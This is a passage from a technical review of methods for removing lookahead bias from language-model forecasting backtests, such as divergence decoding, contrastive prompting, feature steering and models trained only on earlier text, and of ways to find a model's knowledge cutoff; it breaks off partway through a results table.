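*Anonymization and Information Loss* also compared calls from the last year before the cutoff with later ones. Masking removed about as much useful information in both periods, and the original text was not significantly more informative before the cutoff. The paper concludes that, for this task, masking does more harm than the lookahead bias it is supposed to prevent. That conclusion is reasonable for sentiment in earnings calls, where the text itself contains most of the answer, but it doesn't carry over to forecasts of elections or share prices years ahead. The earlier calls were also close to the cutoff, so the training text may have contained few reports of what followed.

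Masking can also make a bad result hard to interpret. Lopez-Lira and colleagues accept a masked backtest as evidence of skill only if the remaining task does not depend on later facts and the model does significantly better than chance. If it does no better than chance, the model may lack skill, or the masking may have removed information it needed.

### Subtracting what a small model learned

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Merchant and Levy's method, divergence decoding, leaves the text alone and changes these scores. The aim is to imitate a large model trained only up to the as-of date. The evaluator takes two copies of a much smaller model and fine-tunes one on the material to forget, such as text from after 2010, and the other on material to retain, such as text from before 2010.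 At each token, the large model's scores change according to the difference between the small ones:

adjusted score = l_P + α(l_q − l_p)

Here l_P is the large model's score for the token, l_q is the score from the small model trained on the earlier text, and l_p is the score from the small model trained on the later text. α sets the strength of the correction. The adjusted probability is proportional to P × (q/p)^α, so the correction makes a token less likely if the small model trained on the later text gives it a higher probability than the other small model does.

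Suppose a sentence begins "On Wednesday, Kodak's shares", and the large model gives "rose" 80 percent and "fell" 20 percent. If the small model trained on later text also gives 80 and 20, and the one trained without it gives 50 and 50, then with α = 1 the large model's probabilities become 50 and 50. But if the small model trained on later text has memorised the surge less well and gives 60 and 40, the adjusted probabilities are about 73 and 27. With α = 1, the method removes only as much memory as that small model has, and the evaluator would have to find a larger α to remove the rest.

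A second version finds the k tokens whose scores the later text raised most and prevents the large model from producing them.

Merchant and Levy first tried the method on MUSE, a general test of whether a model can forget chosen news articles and still answer other questions. The method matched or beat earlier ones in how closely its results resembled those of a model retrained without the articles. It worked even when the helpers were trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it and take very little compute to run.

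They then tested the method on company takeovers that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had memorised. They divided the deals into two sets, targeted one for forgetting and asked the model to suggest companies that a buyer might acquire. Both versions of the method significantly reduced the number of memorised deals the model produced, with almost no loss on MMLU. Swapping the sets guards against the possibility that one contained easier deals.

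This is good evidence that the method can suppress known items, but a backtest has to block everything after a date, including events that nobody thought to list. In their other financial test, Merchant and Levy had Gemma choose airline shares, and subtracted reports from 2014 to 2016 in favour of reports from 2022 to 2024. The model then relied less on the airlines' old reputations. This shows that the method can shift a judgement as well as suppress a name, but the test replaced old information with new, and a backtest has to do the reverse.

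With a 27-billion-parameter model and two helpers of 4 billion each, the method takes only about 30 percent more computation per token. A more serious limitation is that it requires all three models to put answers in the same form. If the large model is about to write a company's name after "1." and a helper would write a ticker symbol, the difference between the helpers' scores is mostly noise. Merchant and Levy reduced the problem by training the helpers on questions and answers that the large model had written.

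The correction leaves the large model's weights unchanged, so the model still computes its own scores with everything it has memorised. It affects only words that the two helpers score differently. If both give "promising" the same score, the large model can stop naming the company that was later acquired but still call it promising.

### Subtracting a prompt that brings out memory

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, do without the helpers by running one model on two prompts. Their method, FinCAD, is for trading backtests, in which a model reads a summary of a share's past prices and decides whether to buy, sell or hold. The first prompt contains the stock, the date, the task and the price data. The second has the same stock, date and task but no data, and its opening instruction is designed to bring out whatever the model remembers. FinCAD combines the scores from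 the two prompts for each token:

adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

The formula comes from context-aware decoding, a technique for making models rely on a supplied document instead of incorrect information learned in training. Here the formula subtracts the effect of accurate information the model memorised about later events.

An automatic search finds the opening instruction. It starts with a request to recall what the training data contained about the company, tries different wordings, and keeps the one that most often leads the model to recall correctly whether a share rose or fell over the next 63 trading days. The search uses at most 200 examples from 2005 to 2015.

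The wording of the instruction has a large effect on the correction. Suppose that in the first prompt, the evidence adds e to the score for "buy" over "sell" and memory adds m. Suppose also that the second prompt brings out memory at λ times that strength. If these effects simply add up, the adjusted score is

(1 + α)(e + m) − αλm = (1 + α)e + (1 + α − αλ)m

With α = 1, an ordinary memory prompt (λ = 1) leaves 2e + m, which doubles the weight of the evidence but keeps the memory at full strength. The memory cancels completely if the prompt brings it out twice as strongly (λ = 2), and anything stronger pushes the decision away from what happened. Even complete cancellation leaves 2e rather than e, which wouldn't change a choice between buying and selling but would make a probability too extreme and distort its Brier score.

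The strength α varies by stock and date. The model completes a sentence about which way the share went after the date, and FinCAD measures its uncertainty H, where 0 means that it is sure of the direction and 1 that it has no idea. FinCAD also records the average uncertainty H̄ for the same stock over twelve earlier dates and how much it varied, σ. Up to a cap, the strength is then

α = α_max × min(1, σ/σ_ref) × max(0, (H̄ − H)/Δ)

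where σ_ref and Δ are constants set for each model. The correction is strong only if the model's confidence varies with the date and is unusually high on this one. The reason for the first condition is that a model that is always optimistic about NVIDIA may just think it is a good company, and an honest forecaster could have thought so too.

Li and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on the shares of five large technology companies. Each test began with $100,000 and covered 2010 to 2020. The table gives the final values, in thousands of dollars, for Qwen2.5-14B and for buying and holding each share.

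| Share | Buy and hold | Model alone | Model with FinCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 1,379 | 1,089 | 237 |
| Microsoft | 654 | 652 | 255 |
| Apple | 1,106 | 982 | 806 |
| Netflix | 4,075 | 2,572 | 1,491 |
| Amazon | 1,355 | 1,237 | 889 |

FinCAD lowered the final value by 45 percent on average, and by 19 percent for another model, Phi-4. Li and colleagues interpret such falls as corrections of lookahead bias, but there is reason to doubt this. Even without FinCAD (the first column of numbers), Qwen2.5-14B did worse than someone who bought each share and held it. The model may still have used its memory, but its returns give little sign that it knew the future. All five shares rose enormously, so any change that made the model hold them less often would have lowered its returns, whether or not it removed a memory.

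The results for 2025 are a better test, because 2025 is after the models' cutoffs and a selective method should change nothing when there is no outcome to recall. For the five large companies, FinCAD left all of Phi-4's results and three of Qwen2.5-14B's unchanged. But it changed the final values for one medium-sized and one small company by about 10 to 16 percent in both models. The test is also not fully independent, because Li and colleagues set σ_ref using the models' confidence on dates after the cutoff.

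Their most useful evidence is a comparison of model rankings from two periods. They had eleven models trade a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and ranked them by Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. If memory distorts a backtest, the ranking for 2010 to 2020 should predict the ranking for 2025 poorly. The table gives the average rank correlation over all possible groups of seven models, where 1 means identical rankings.

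| Treatment of the 2010–2020 backtest | Correlation with 2025 ranking |
|---|---|
| None | 0.779 |
| Names and tickers replaced | 0.547 |
| Stronger instruction not to look ahead | 0.482 |
| FinCAD | 0.846 |

FinCAD was the only treatment that improved the ranking, but the uncorrected backtest was already a fairly good guide. When Li and colleagues left out Qwen2.5-14B, FinCAD no longer improved the correlation. With a single year of later data and one run per condition, FinCAD's correlation of 0.846 may not be reliably better than the uncorrected 0.779. Replacing names with placeholders did poorly, but the models still had the price history, so this is weak evidence about entity neutering.

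On five general tests of reasoning, knowledge and programming, FinCAD's effect on the models' average accuracy ranged from a gain of 2.2 percentage points to a loss of 4.3. But DeepSeek-7B lost 21.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 7.8 on competition mathematics. Because these tests contain no shares or dates, Li and colleagues used a fixed strength for each model. For all five models, it was lower than the average strength in the backtests of large companies, so the loss of ability may have been greater in those backtests.

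Li and colleagues say that the method removes only part of the bias and that nobody has tried it on much larger models. The method can't show that a model has forgotten anything, because the second prompt works only if the memory is still in the weights. A strong correction also doesn't always change what the model does. On the first trading day of three Phi-4 runs, the model bought the same number of shares as before, even though α was between 2.4 and 3.0.

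### Steering internal features

Divergence decoding and FinCAD adjust a model's scores after it has done most of its computation. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, intervened earlier, while the model was still processing the text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Individual features often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a kind of date. If x is the internal state at one layer, the feature strengths z and the reconstructed state x̂ are

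z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrices W and the constants b come from training the autoencoder, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. To steer the model, a researcher picks a feature j, changes its strength from z_j to a chosen value ν and returns the result to the model:

x̂_steered = x̂ + (ν − z_j) d_j

where d_j is the direction in the model's internal state that belongs to the feature.

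Merchant and Levy used questions from the prediction market Kalshi to look for useful features. Each prompt gave the date the market had opened, and they kept only questions that the model answered the same way four times. They counted an answer as time-aware if it matched the outcome the market had favoured at the time, and as lookahead if it matched what eventually happened although the market had favoured something else. They then looked for features more active in one group than in the other.

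In Gemma 3 27B, this produced two candidate features for time-awareness and three for lookahead. Only one of the five proved useful, a time-awareness feature automatically labelled "by and before".

They tested the features on two other tasks. In one, the model was set about a year before a real deal became public and had to name three companies that the buyer might want to acquire. Naming the actual target counted as lookahead, after an allowance for correct guesses that didn't rely on later knowledge. In the other, the model had to predict what would drive a pharmaceutical company's growth, and mentioning a drug or joint venture that was not yet public counted as lookahead. Amplifying time-awareness features substantially reduced lookahead in both tasks. Suppressing the lookahead features had no comparable effect.

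Steering did not reliably change the answers to the Kalshi questions, even when Merchant and Levy removed the multiple-choice options. They suspect the model lacks information about what people expected at the time, so steering it away from the real outcome leaves it without a better answer. When asked about takeovers, by contrast, it can name another plausible company. This is a serious limitation for backtests, because most forecasting benchmarks consist of questions like Kalshi's.

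Merchant and Levy describe the effect as making the model better at following instructions such as "Do not use information from after" a given date. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves the later facts in its weights, so the model may still use them without mentioning them. Nie (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, found that putting a past date in the prompt removed most of the models' claims to know an outcome but left their accuracy unchanged. The takeover and drug tests count names in the model's answers and reasoning, so they can't detect a memory that only makes the model more optimistic about a company.

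Merchant and Levy considered only settings that kept at least 90 percent of the model's original performance on two difficult tests of knowledge and reasoning, because stronger steering made its writing much worse. This limit still allows a noticeable loss. The score for one feature in Qwen 3.5 27B was also misleadingly good, because amplifying the feature made the model answer from the wrong date, which was partly why it avoided later facts.

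They don't consider steering a complete solution and suggest combining it, at moderate strength, with divergence decoding, better prompts and further training in time-awareness.

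## The case for models trained only on earlier text

Masking, divergence decoding and steering all leave later facts in a model's weights. Developers of a point-in-time model instead train it only on text from before a fixed date. If every document is that old, the model has no later facts to recall, so its forecasts need no correction. In practice, developers may fail to keep later text out, and the resulting models may not be good enough to be worth testing.

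### Dating the text

Developers first need a date for every document. Many recent models learn from FineWeb, a cleaned collection of web pages that the Common Crawl project has copied since 2013. *DATEDGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a page's timestamp records when the crawler copied it, so a page with a 2015 timestamp may date from the 1990s.

For a backtest, a crawl date is more useful than a publication date, because a copy crawled in 2015 can't contain anything the page's owner added in 2018. Suppose a blogger writes about house prices in 2006 and in 2009 adds a paragraph about the crash. If the surviving copy is from 2013, a filter based on publication date will let that paragraph into the training data of a model with a 2006 cutoff. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes FineWeb's timestamps as publication dates, but Yan and colleagues used a version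 of the same collection, so the timestamps are probably crawl dates, which would make the filter safer than the description suggests.

FineWeb can't be used for cutoffs before 2013. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) wanted cutoffs from 1999 onwards, so they selected web pages, news articles and scientific papers by publication date. Their models could therefore have been trained on later edits, unless the copies also dated from before the cutoff. This selection also left them with only 7 billion tokens of text from before 2000.

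Developers date old books and newspapers using library catalogues and dates in the text. Constantin (2026), in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, describes building a small model of pre-1900 English at home for about $80 in computing. Constantin discarded every undated document, however good the text, and could establish the year with certainty for only 5,300 books from Project Gutenberg, an online library.

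### A model for each year

A backtest that covers many years needs many models, because a model with a 2015 cutoff is out of date by 2020, and using a 2020 cutoff instead would contaminate the test for 2015. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes an early answer, Sarkar's StoriesLM (2024), a family of 110-million-parameter models with cutoffs between 1900 and 1963. Sarkar trained the models in sequence on newspapers. Arunkumar and colleagues explain that each model starts from the previous year's weights and is trained on one more year of news. Drinkall and colleagues released another series, Time Machine GPT, in 2024.

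He and colleagues extended the chain to 2024 with two families, ChronoBERT, which turns text into vectors, and ChronoGPT, which generates text and has about 1.5 billion parameters. Because they had so little text from before 2000, they trained the first ChronoBERT on it more than 70 times over and the first ChronoGPT about three times. They then trained both on another 65 billion tokens in chronological order and saved a version after each year's text, which gave 26 models per family. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, even the 1999 ChronoBERT beat StoriesLM and at least matched BERT, a widely used model with no date restriction.

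Yan and colleagues trained each of their twelve DatedGPT models, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, rather than in a chain. Because the models have the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, a difference between two of them should come from the content of that text. In a chain, the later model has also been trained for longer. The drawback of training from scratch is that each model takes about 2,000 GPU-hours.

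Brini (2026), in *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls*, tried both approaches on small models that match analysts' questions to executives' answers. Continuing to train the previous year's model took about an hour, while training a new one from scratch took about 20. The continued models ranked the right answer first 0.7 percentage points more often, but probably only because they had been trained on more text. A 2024 model that Brini trained from scratch on twice as much text did about as well as the continued one.

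Yearly training may not be worth the effort for every task. Brini reports that PALM's developers found no evidence that a newer model forecast next-day share returns better than the one it replaced. They keep the original weights and train a small add-on on text from before each trading decision. But the add-on can't remove what the original model learned, so this is safe only if that model's cutoff precedes the backtest.

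### Tuning without later knowledge

A model trained only to continue text is awkward to question, so developers tune it on examples of instructions and good responses. Modern people or language models wrote most of the available examples, so this tuning can reintroduce the later facts that developers excluded from the training text.

Yan and colleagues made their own examples for each year. One language model picked suitable documents from that year's training text, and another turned them into questions and answers. The second model could use only words from the document, plus function words such as conjunctions and pronouns. A script discarded any pair that broke this rule, leaving about 60,000 pairs per year.

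This rule keeps out any name that the document doesn't contain, but the modern models can still influence the examples through their choice of documents and questions. A model trained on the news of 2020 might rate a 2019 article about coronaviruses as unusually informative. Any such effect is probably much smaller than that of a stated fact, and the restriction seems to do little harm to performance. When Yan and colleagues used their examples to tune the largest model from *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, its average benchmark score was 44.0, compared with 40.3 for the version its developers had tuned.

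Those developers had started with modern instruction data and asked a small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, to remove examples containing time-sensitive facts. But their prompt defines a time-sensitive fact as one that could become outdated, rather than one from after the cutoff. They told the model to keep the statement "React 18 introduced concurrent rendering", on the grounds that a historical fact about technology won't change. React 18, a tool for building websites, came out in 2022, so the statement could give a model with a 2013 cutoff information from nine years later.

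The damage to forecasts is probably slight. The filter is prompted to reject dated events, such as the 2024 Olympics, and most of the data concerns mathematics, programming or the format of answers. Still, the tuned models are not strictly point-in-time, so an evaluator who needs a strict cutoff should use the untuned versions.

### How good the models are

*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* presents two series of models, PIT-1.5B and PIT-4B, named after their parameter counts. PIT-1.5B was trained on 170 billion tokens of FineWeb and PIT-4B on 1 trillion. Each series came from a single training run that went through the text in chronological order, with yearly checkpoints saved from 2013 to 2024. The PIT-4B run took about 28,000 GPU-hours.

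The table compares the 2024 versions with three models trained without a date restriction. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, PIQA tests physical common sense, and ARC consists of school science questions. Scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt.

| Model | Parameters | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge |
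|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | 1.5 billion | 43.9 | 66.5 | 52.5 | 29.5 |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | 53.2 | 70.5 | 52.0 | 34.7 |
| PIT-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 64.3 | 76.1 | 49.5 | 30.4 |
| PIT-4B | 4 billion | 72.2 | 78.9 | 54.4 | 35.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B (unrestricted) | 1 billion | 62.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 38.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B (unrestricted) | 4 billion | 76.0 | 80.0 | 81.8 | 54.9 |
| LLaMA-7B (unrestricted) | 7 billion | 76.0 | 79.7 | 72.1 | 44.3 |

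PIT-4B scores close to the unrestricted models on HellaSwag and PIQA. Its developers say that eliminating lookahead bias reduces performance "very little", which is hard to reconcile with the last two columns. On the easier science questions, PIT-4B scores 27 points below Gemma-3-4B and 18 below Gemma-3-1B, a model a quarter of its size. It averages 58.1 over the developers' seven tests, compared with 58.5 for Gemma-3-1B and 69.2 for Gemma-3-4B.

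But the date restriction can't be the reason for the poor science scores, because these versions were trained on text up to 2024 and school science has hardly changed. The choice of text may matter more. DatedGPT nearly matches PIT-4B on both ARC tests with a tenth of the training text, possibly because Yan and colleagues trained it on a part of FineWeb selected for its educational content.

Yan and colleagues report that their tuned 2024 DatedGPT model averages 41.8, compared with 41.1 for SmolLM-1.7B, an unrestricted model of similar size. The lead comes entirely from a test of following instructions about format and length. Without that test, DatedGPT averages 42.9 and SmolLM averages 45.4. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, every DatedGPT model scores between 23 and 26 percent, about what guessing among four options would give.

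All these comparisons use the 2024 versions, which are the least useful for a backtest. A forecast as of 2014 needs the 2013 version, which in a single chronological training run has been trained on only the first part of the text. The tuned PIT-4B models with cutoffs up to 2020 followed instructions less well than the later ones, by 2 to 4 percentage points, although the untuned models showed the opposite pattern. DatedGPT's early models were trained on as much text as its late ones and are nearly as good on most tests. HellaSwag is an exception, where scores rise by about six points between the 2013 and 2024 models.

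### Models of the more distant past

Other developers have gone back much further. Luo and colleagues list models including TimeCapsuleLLM, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, Mr. Chatterbox, trained on Victorian British texts, and the Ranke-4B family, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. Their own TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) applies the same approach to Polish text from before 1918.

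The largest of these models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, as they describe in *Introducing talkie*. They chose that cutoff because works from 1930 or earlier are out of copyright in the United States.

Levine and colleagues used talkie to measure how surprising the future is to a model of the past. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the "On This Day" feature in the *New York Times* and computed the probability that talkie assigns to each text. If p is that probability and n is the length of the text in bytes (about one per letter in English), then

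surprise = −log₂(p) / n

measured in bits per byte. A description of 100 letters with a surprise of 1.2 has a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰. At a surprise of 1.5 the probability is 2⁻¹⁵⁰, about a billion times smaller. The average surprise rose after 1930, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, with Llama-3.1-8B as a control. Llama's training text probably covered all the events. The historical models' surprise began to rise around their cutoffs, while Llama's stayed roughly flat, falling slightly. So the rise reflects what was missing from the historical models' training text, and not simply that later events are harder to describe.

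This is reasonable evidence that the cutoffs are roughly right, but it is little evidence of forecasting ability. A forecaster has to judge which of several outcomes is most likely, and the test gives the model only the outcome that occurred. talkie might assign equally high probabilities to "Roosevelt won the 1936 election" and "Landon won the 1936 election". A description of a satellite launch is also improbable partly because its vocabulary is new, whereas a peace treaty in 1995 can be described in much the same words as one in 1895. The *Times* also chose the events with hindsight, so even a model that assigned them high probabilities might have done the same for many events that never happened. Levine and colleagues present the test as an early attempt and plan better ones.

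The rise might be steepest in the 1950s because the world changed gradually after 1930, or because talkie's training data included some text about the 1930s and 1940s.

### How later text gets in

Levine and colleagues' own model, talkie, is not free of contamination, although they call historical models "contamination-free by construction". When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his New Deal laws. It dated his presidency to 1933–1937, which would fit a source from his first term. The 13-billion-parameter version could also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

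Wrong dates in catalogues are one cause of leaks. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the foundation of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other serials. The catalogue may date a whole serial by the year it began, so a journal that first appeared before 1913 could pass the filter with all its later volumes.

Even a correctly dated book can contain newer text. A publisher may have added an introduction or footnotes to a reprint, and libraries add stamps, catalogue numbers and donors' names. TimeCapsuleLLM sometimes produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". Luo and colleagues removed such additions with hand-written rules. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise word sequences out of place in text from before 1931 and used it to filter their documents. But they applied it to whole documents, so a modern introduction to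 a long Victorian novel could probably get through.

Transcribing scanned pages causes a less obvious leak. The most accurate transcription software uses modern language models, which Levine and colleagues found sometimes insert modern facts. Older software doesn't do this but makes many more mistakes. In their experiments, a model trained on the older software's output learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, or about 70 percent after simple cleaning. The researchers are now building their own transcription system from historical material.

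Talkie's tuning used modern models. Levine and colleagues began with examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides. They then trained talkie to produce answers that Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated highly, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shapes its behaviour anachronistically, and an earlier version wrote everything as lists. Style is harmless in a backtest, but a judge that has read about the outcomes could also prefer answers that turned out to be right.

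A modern judge's standards can also be rather arbitrary. When the *Wieszcz-XIX* project asked five modern models which of 301 passages by its historical models expressed prejudice, the share they flagged ranged from 6.3 to 39.9 percent.

Luo and colleagues tested several historical models for leaks by describing an event and asking what it was and what year it happened. The strict score requires the correct year and some other correct information, while the relaxed score requires only the other information. The table gives both scores as percentages of events.

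| Model (tuned version) | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 34.5 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-1900 | 5.6 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The last two columns are less reassuring when compared with the first two. Mr. Chatterbox could hardly recall anything from its own period, so its failure to recall later events is not evidence that its training text was clean. Only talkie recalls enough for the test to be informative. Its strict score of zero seems to conflict with its developers' earlier finding about Roosevelt, but a model can absorb the outline of the New Deal without being able to give the year of a particular event.

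Checks on the web-based models have similar limits. Yan and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text badly, on company news headlines from each quarter between 2013 and 2024. For the model with a 2020 cutoff, perplexity began to rise around 2020 and kept rising, and the other models showed the same pattern around their own cutoffs. This test would reveal a large filtering error, such as a misdated year of news, but not a few hundred stray pages, which hardly change an average.

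Arunkumar and colleagues tested ChronoGPT and DatedGPT models directly for memorised outcomes. They asked about US growth and compared each model's answers on quarters before and after its cutoff. The differences went in both directions and none was statistically distinguishable from zero, so the test neither showed memorisation in these small models nor ruled it out. They also asked whether the Federal Reserve had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date. The DatedGPT models scored 0.79 on 31 rate changes that should not have been in their training data, where blind guessing gives 0.5. Arunkumar and colleagues assume that some regularity in the dates explains this score, but they could not identify it, and a small leak of later text into the training data would produce much the same result.

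Later text can also enter through other parts of a forecasting system. Brini's retrieval models needed transcripts of companies' earnings calls, but the supplier revises these for weeks after a call, so the saved version was sometimes newer than the cutoff. This affected 6.7 percent of the calls for 2010 and at most 1.4 percent in later years. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can also reveal dates. If it stores 2008 and 2015 as single tokens but splits 2019 and 2024 in two, a model can learn to date a text by how its years are split. Brini therefore made every digit a separate token.

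A point-in-time model gives a clean backtest only if the tools that feed it, such as search, are also trained only on text available at the time. Brini gave a ChronoGPT model questions from past earnings calls, along with three passages picked by a search model. When a search model trained up to 2024 replaced the one available at the time, the three passages included the right one for 65.8 percent of questions, up from 63.5 percent, and ChronoGPT predicted the executives' actual words better. Extra training on old text did not improve the search, so the improvement came from the later text.

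The claim that a model is clean by construction is stronger for some models than for others. The untuned DatedGPT and PIT models rely on crawl dates, which are reliable because a machine records when it copies a page and nobody has to judge how old the page is. Historical models depend on catalogues and scans, so "mostly clean" is a fairer description of them. A single misdated volume should do little harm, since one copy of an outcome had only a weak effect on the models in the experiments with planted text. But misdated volumes are likely to repeat the same outcomes of the most famous events, which a historian would most want the model to forecast.

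### Can a small model stand in for a large one?

Most evaluators want to know how well a leading model forecasts, but a backtest of DatedGPT measures only DatedGPT's forecasting. DatedGPT and the leading models differ in size, training text and tuning. PIT-4B does not quite match Gemma-3-4B or LLaMA-7B, which are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A larger point-in-time model might predict a recession that a small one with the same cutoff misses.

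Yan and colleagues reply that they meant DatedGPT for comparison, not to replace leading models. Two DatedGPT models with different cutoffs are otherwise nearly identical, so an evaluator can give both the same headline and see what the later text adds, as Yan and colleagues do with share returns. Later work cannot make this comparison possible for a model that has already read about the outcomes. The reply is partly convincing, but it addresses a different question. The comparison shows how much memory helps a small model, and a large one may have memorised far more.

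He and colleagues argue that in much financial research, the language model only turns news into vectors, and a separate regression learns to predict returns from them. The regression can adapt to a weaker model's vectors, and in their tests ChronoBERT's trading results were comparable to those of a much larger Llama model. This is a good defence for this kind of work, but it doesn't help someone who wants to ask a model directly for the probability that a government will fall, because there is no regression to adapt to the model's output.

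The developers of PIT-4B argue that the remaining gap is mainly due to scale. Their results give this some support, since the larger model averaged 4.3 points higher than the smaller one. But scaling up requires more text, and less is available for earlier cutoffs. He and colleagues had 7 billion tokens for 1999, less than a two-thousandth of the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3. Old print may contain more text than the early web. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they think is enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

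The best evidence on how much a training cutoff reduces performance comes from comparing talkie with a "modern twin", which has the same architecture and used the same amount of computation but was trained on FineWeb. The twin did better on average. On tests of knowledge, removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved its lead, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic. Scanning errors in talkie's training text may explain some of the remaining gap.

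The style of the benchmarks also puts models trained on old text at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues had everyday HellaSwag questions rewritten in the prose of around 1800, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent, while the modern model Qwen3-4B's score fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent. These results suggest that models can learn language and simple reasoning quite well from old text, but the models tested are all weak by current standards.

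A yearly cutoff creates a problem that more parameters would not solve. For the Kodak headline of 28 July 2020, the newest safe DatedGPT model is the one with a 2019 cutoff. It cannot have memorised the surge in the share price, but its training text also contains almost nothing about Covid-19, which every analyst knew about that July. An evaluator could put news from the first half of 2020 into the prompt, but the model would then have only a few pages of text about the pandemic to work from, and the evaluator would have to make sure that every page was really that old.

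## Where a model's knowledge actually ends

An evaluator who asks a leading model only about events after its training cutoff doesn't need masking, statistical corrections or a specially trained model, but the cutoff is hard to find. A safe test has to start after the date of the latest text the model trained on, which developers don't always publish. Researchers who question the model find the date after which it answers about as badly as if it were guessing, and this is often months before the date of the latest training text.

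### What developers publish

Anthropic gives two dates for its Claude models, a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff". Its specifications page, *Claude Fable 5*, lists both as January 2026. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the dates are five months apart. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) uses a stated cutoff of February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data. An evaluator who relied on the earlier date and tested the model on events from March 2025 onward might include events that were in the training text.

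Some developers publish conflicting cutoff dates or none. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) found two dates for AI21's Jamba Large 1.7, March 2024 and 22 August 2024, in different AI21 sources. DeepSeek publishes no cutoff for V3.2. Jia lists every stated cutoff with the date it was read, because developers change their documentation.

### Why sources end at different dates

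A training set combines many sources, and each may end at a different time. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced a way to date them separately without seeing the training text. They took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles, collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well a model predicted the first 512 tokens. Their measure was perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

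perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

A model that gives every token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better predictions lower the perplexity. A model trained mostly on 2019 versions of the articles should predict those versions best. Cheng and colleagues averaged the perplexities for each month, leaving out the highest and lowest 2.5 percent, and took the month with the lowest average as the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia.

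For three models trained on a collection called the Pile, that month was around March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. For the RedPajama model it was mid-2019, although its training text included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. After searching the training text, Cheng and colleagues attributed the earlier date to the many old copies of Wikipedia articles in web crawls. The filters that remove duplicates miss copies that differ only slightly, for instance in spacing or citation numbers. Over 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training text were versions from before 2023.

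The method therefore finds the version that dominates the training text, which may be much older than the latest one. RedPajama did train on the 2023 copy, so a backtest that began in 2020 would still be exposed to three years of later facts. The effective cutoff indicates how stale a model's answers might be, but it can't show where leakage stops. News articles are better for finding that point, because new ones keep appearing while old ones mostly stay the same. On *New York Times* articles, the perplexity of the Pile models began to rise in early 2020, when their web text ended.

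*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) extended the Wikipedia test to five more models. It also tested OLMo-2, an open model whose training text runs to about 2023, on 18 facts that change regularly. The model often gave an answer that had been correct in an earlier year.

OLMo-2's developers have released its training text, so researchers can also search it directly. Arunkumar and colleagues searched it for statements and minutes of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, using 14-word sequences that had not appeared in any earlier document from the committee. They found 68 percent of the documents released up to 2021 that had such a sequence, and none released from 2023 onwards. The latest document they found was the statement of 2 November 2022, a year before the cutoff the developers give in their description of the model (the model card).

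That doesn't make 2023 a safe year for testing OLMo-2 on interest rates. The search covered only the first stage of pretraining, and an exact match misses paraphrases. For example, a newspaper could have reported a rate rise in 2023 without quoting fourteen consecutive words of the statement.

### Questions about dated news

Researchers usually can't see a commercial model's training text or token probabilities, so they have to ask it questions. Pęzik and colleagues had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports. They kept 1,713 whose answers they considered unpredictable before the event, such as the date on which the actor Adan Canto died. That left about seven questions a week from 2021 to 2025. A language model scored each response from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct answer.

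They then used an algorithm called PELT to divide the scores, in date order, into periods with different averages. It adds a penalty for every extra division, so that it doesn't mark every run of bad answers as a cutoff. The table shows some of the results, along with the cutoff date each model gave when asked.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Drops in score |
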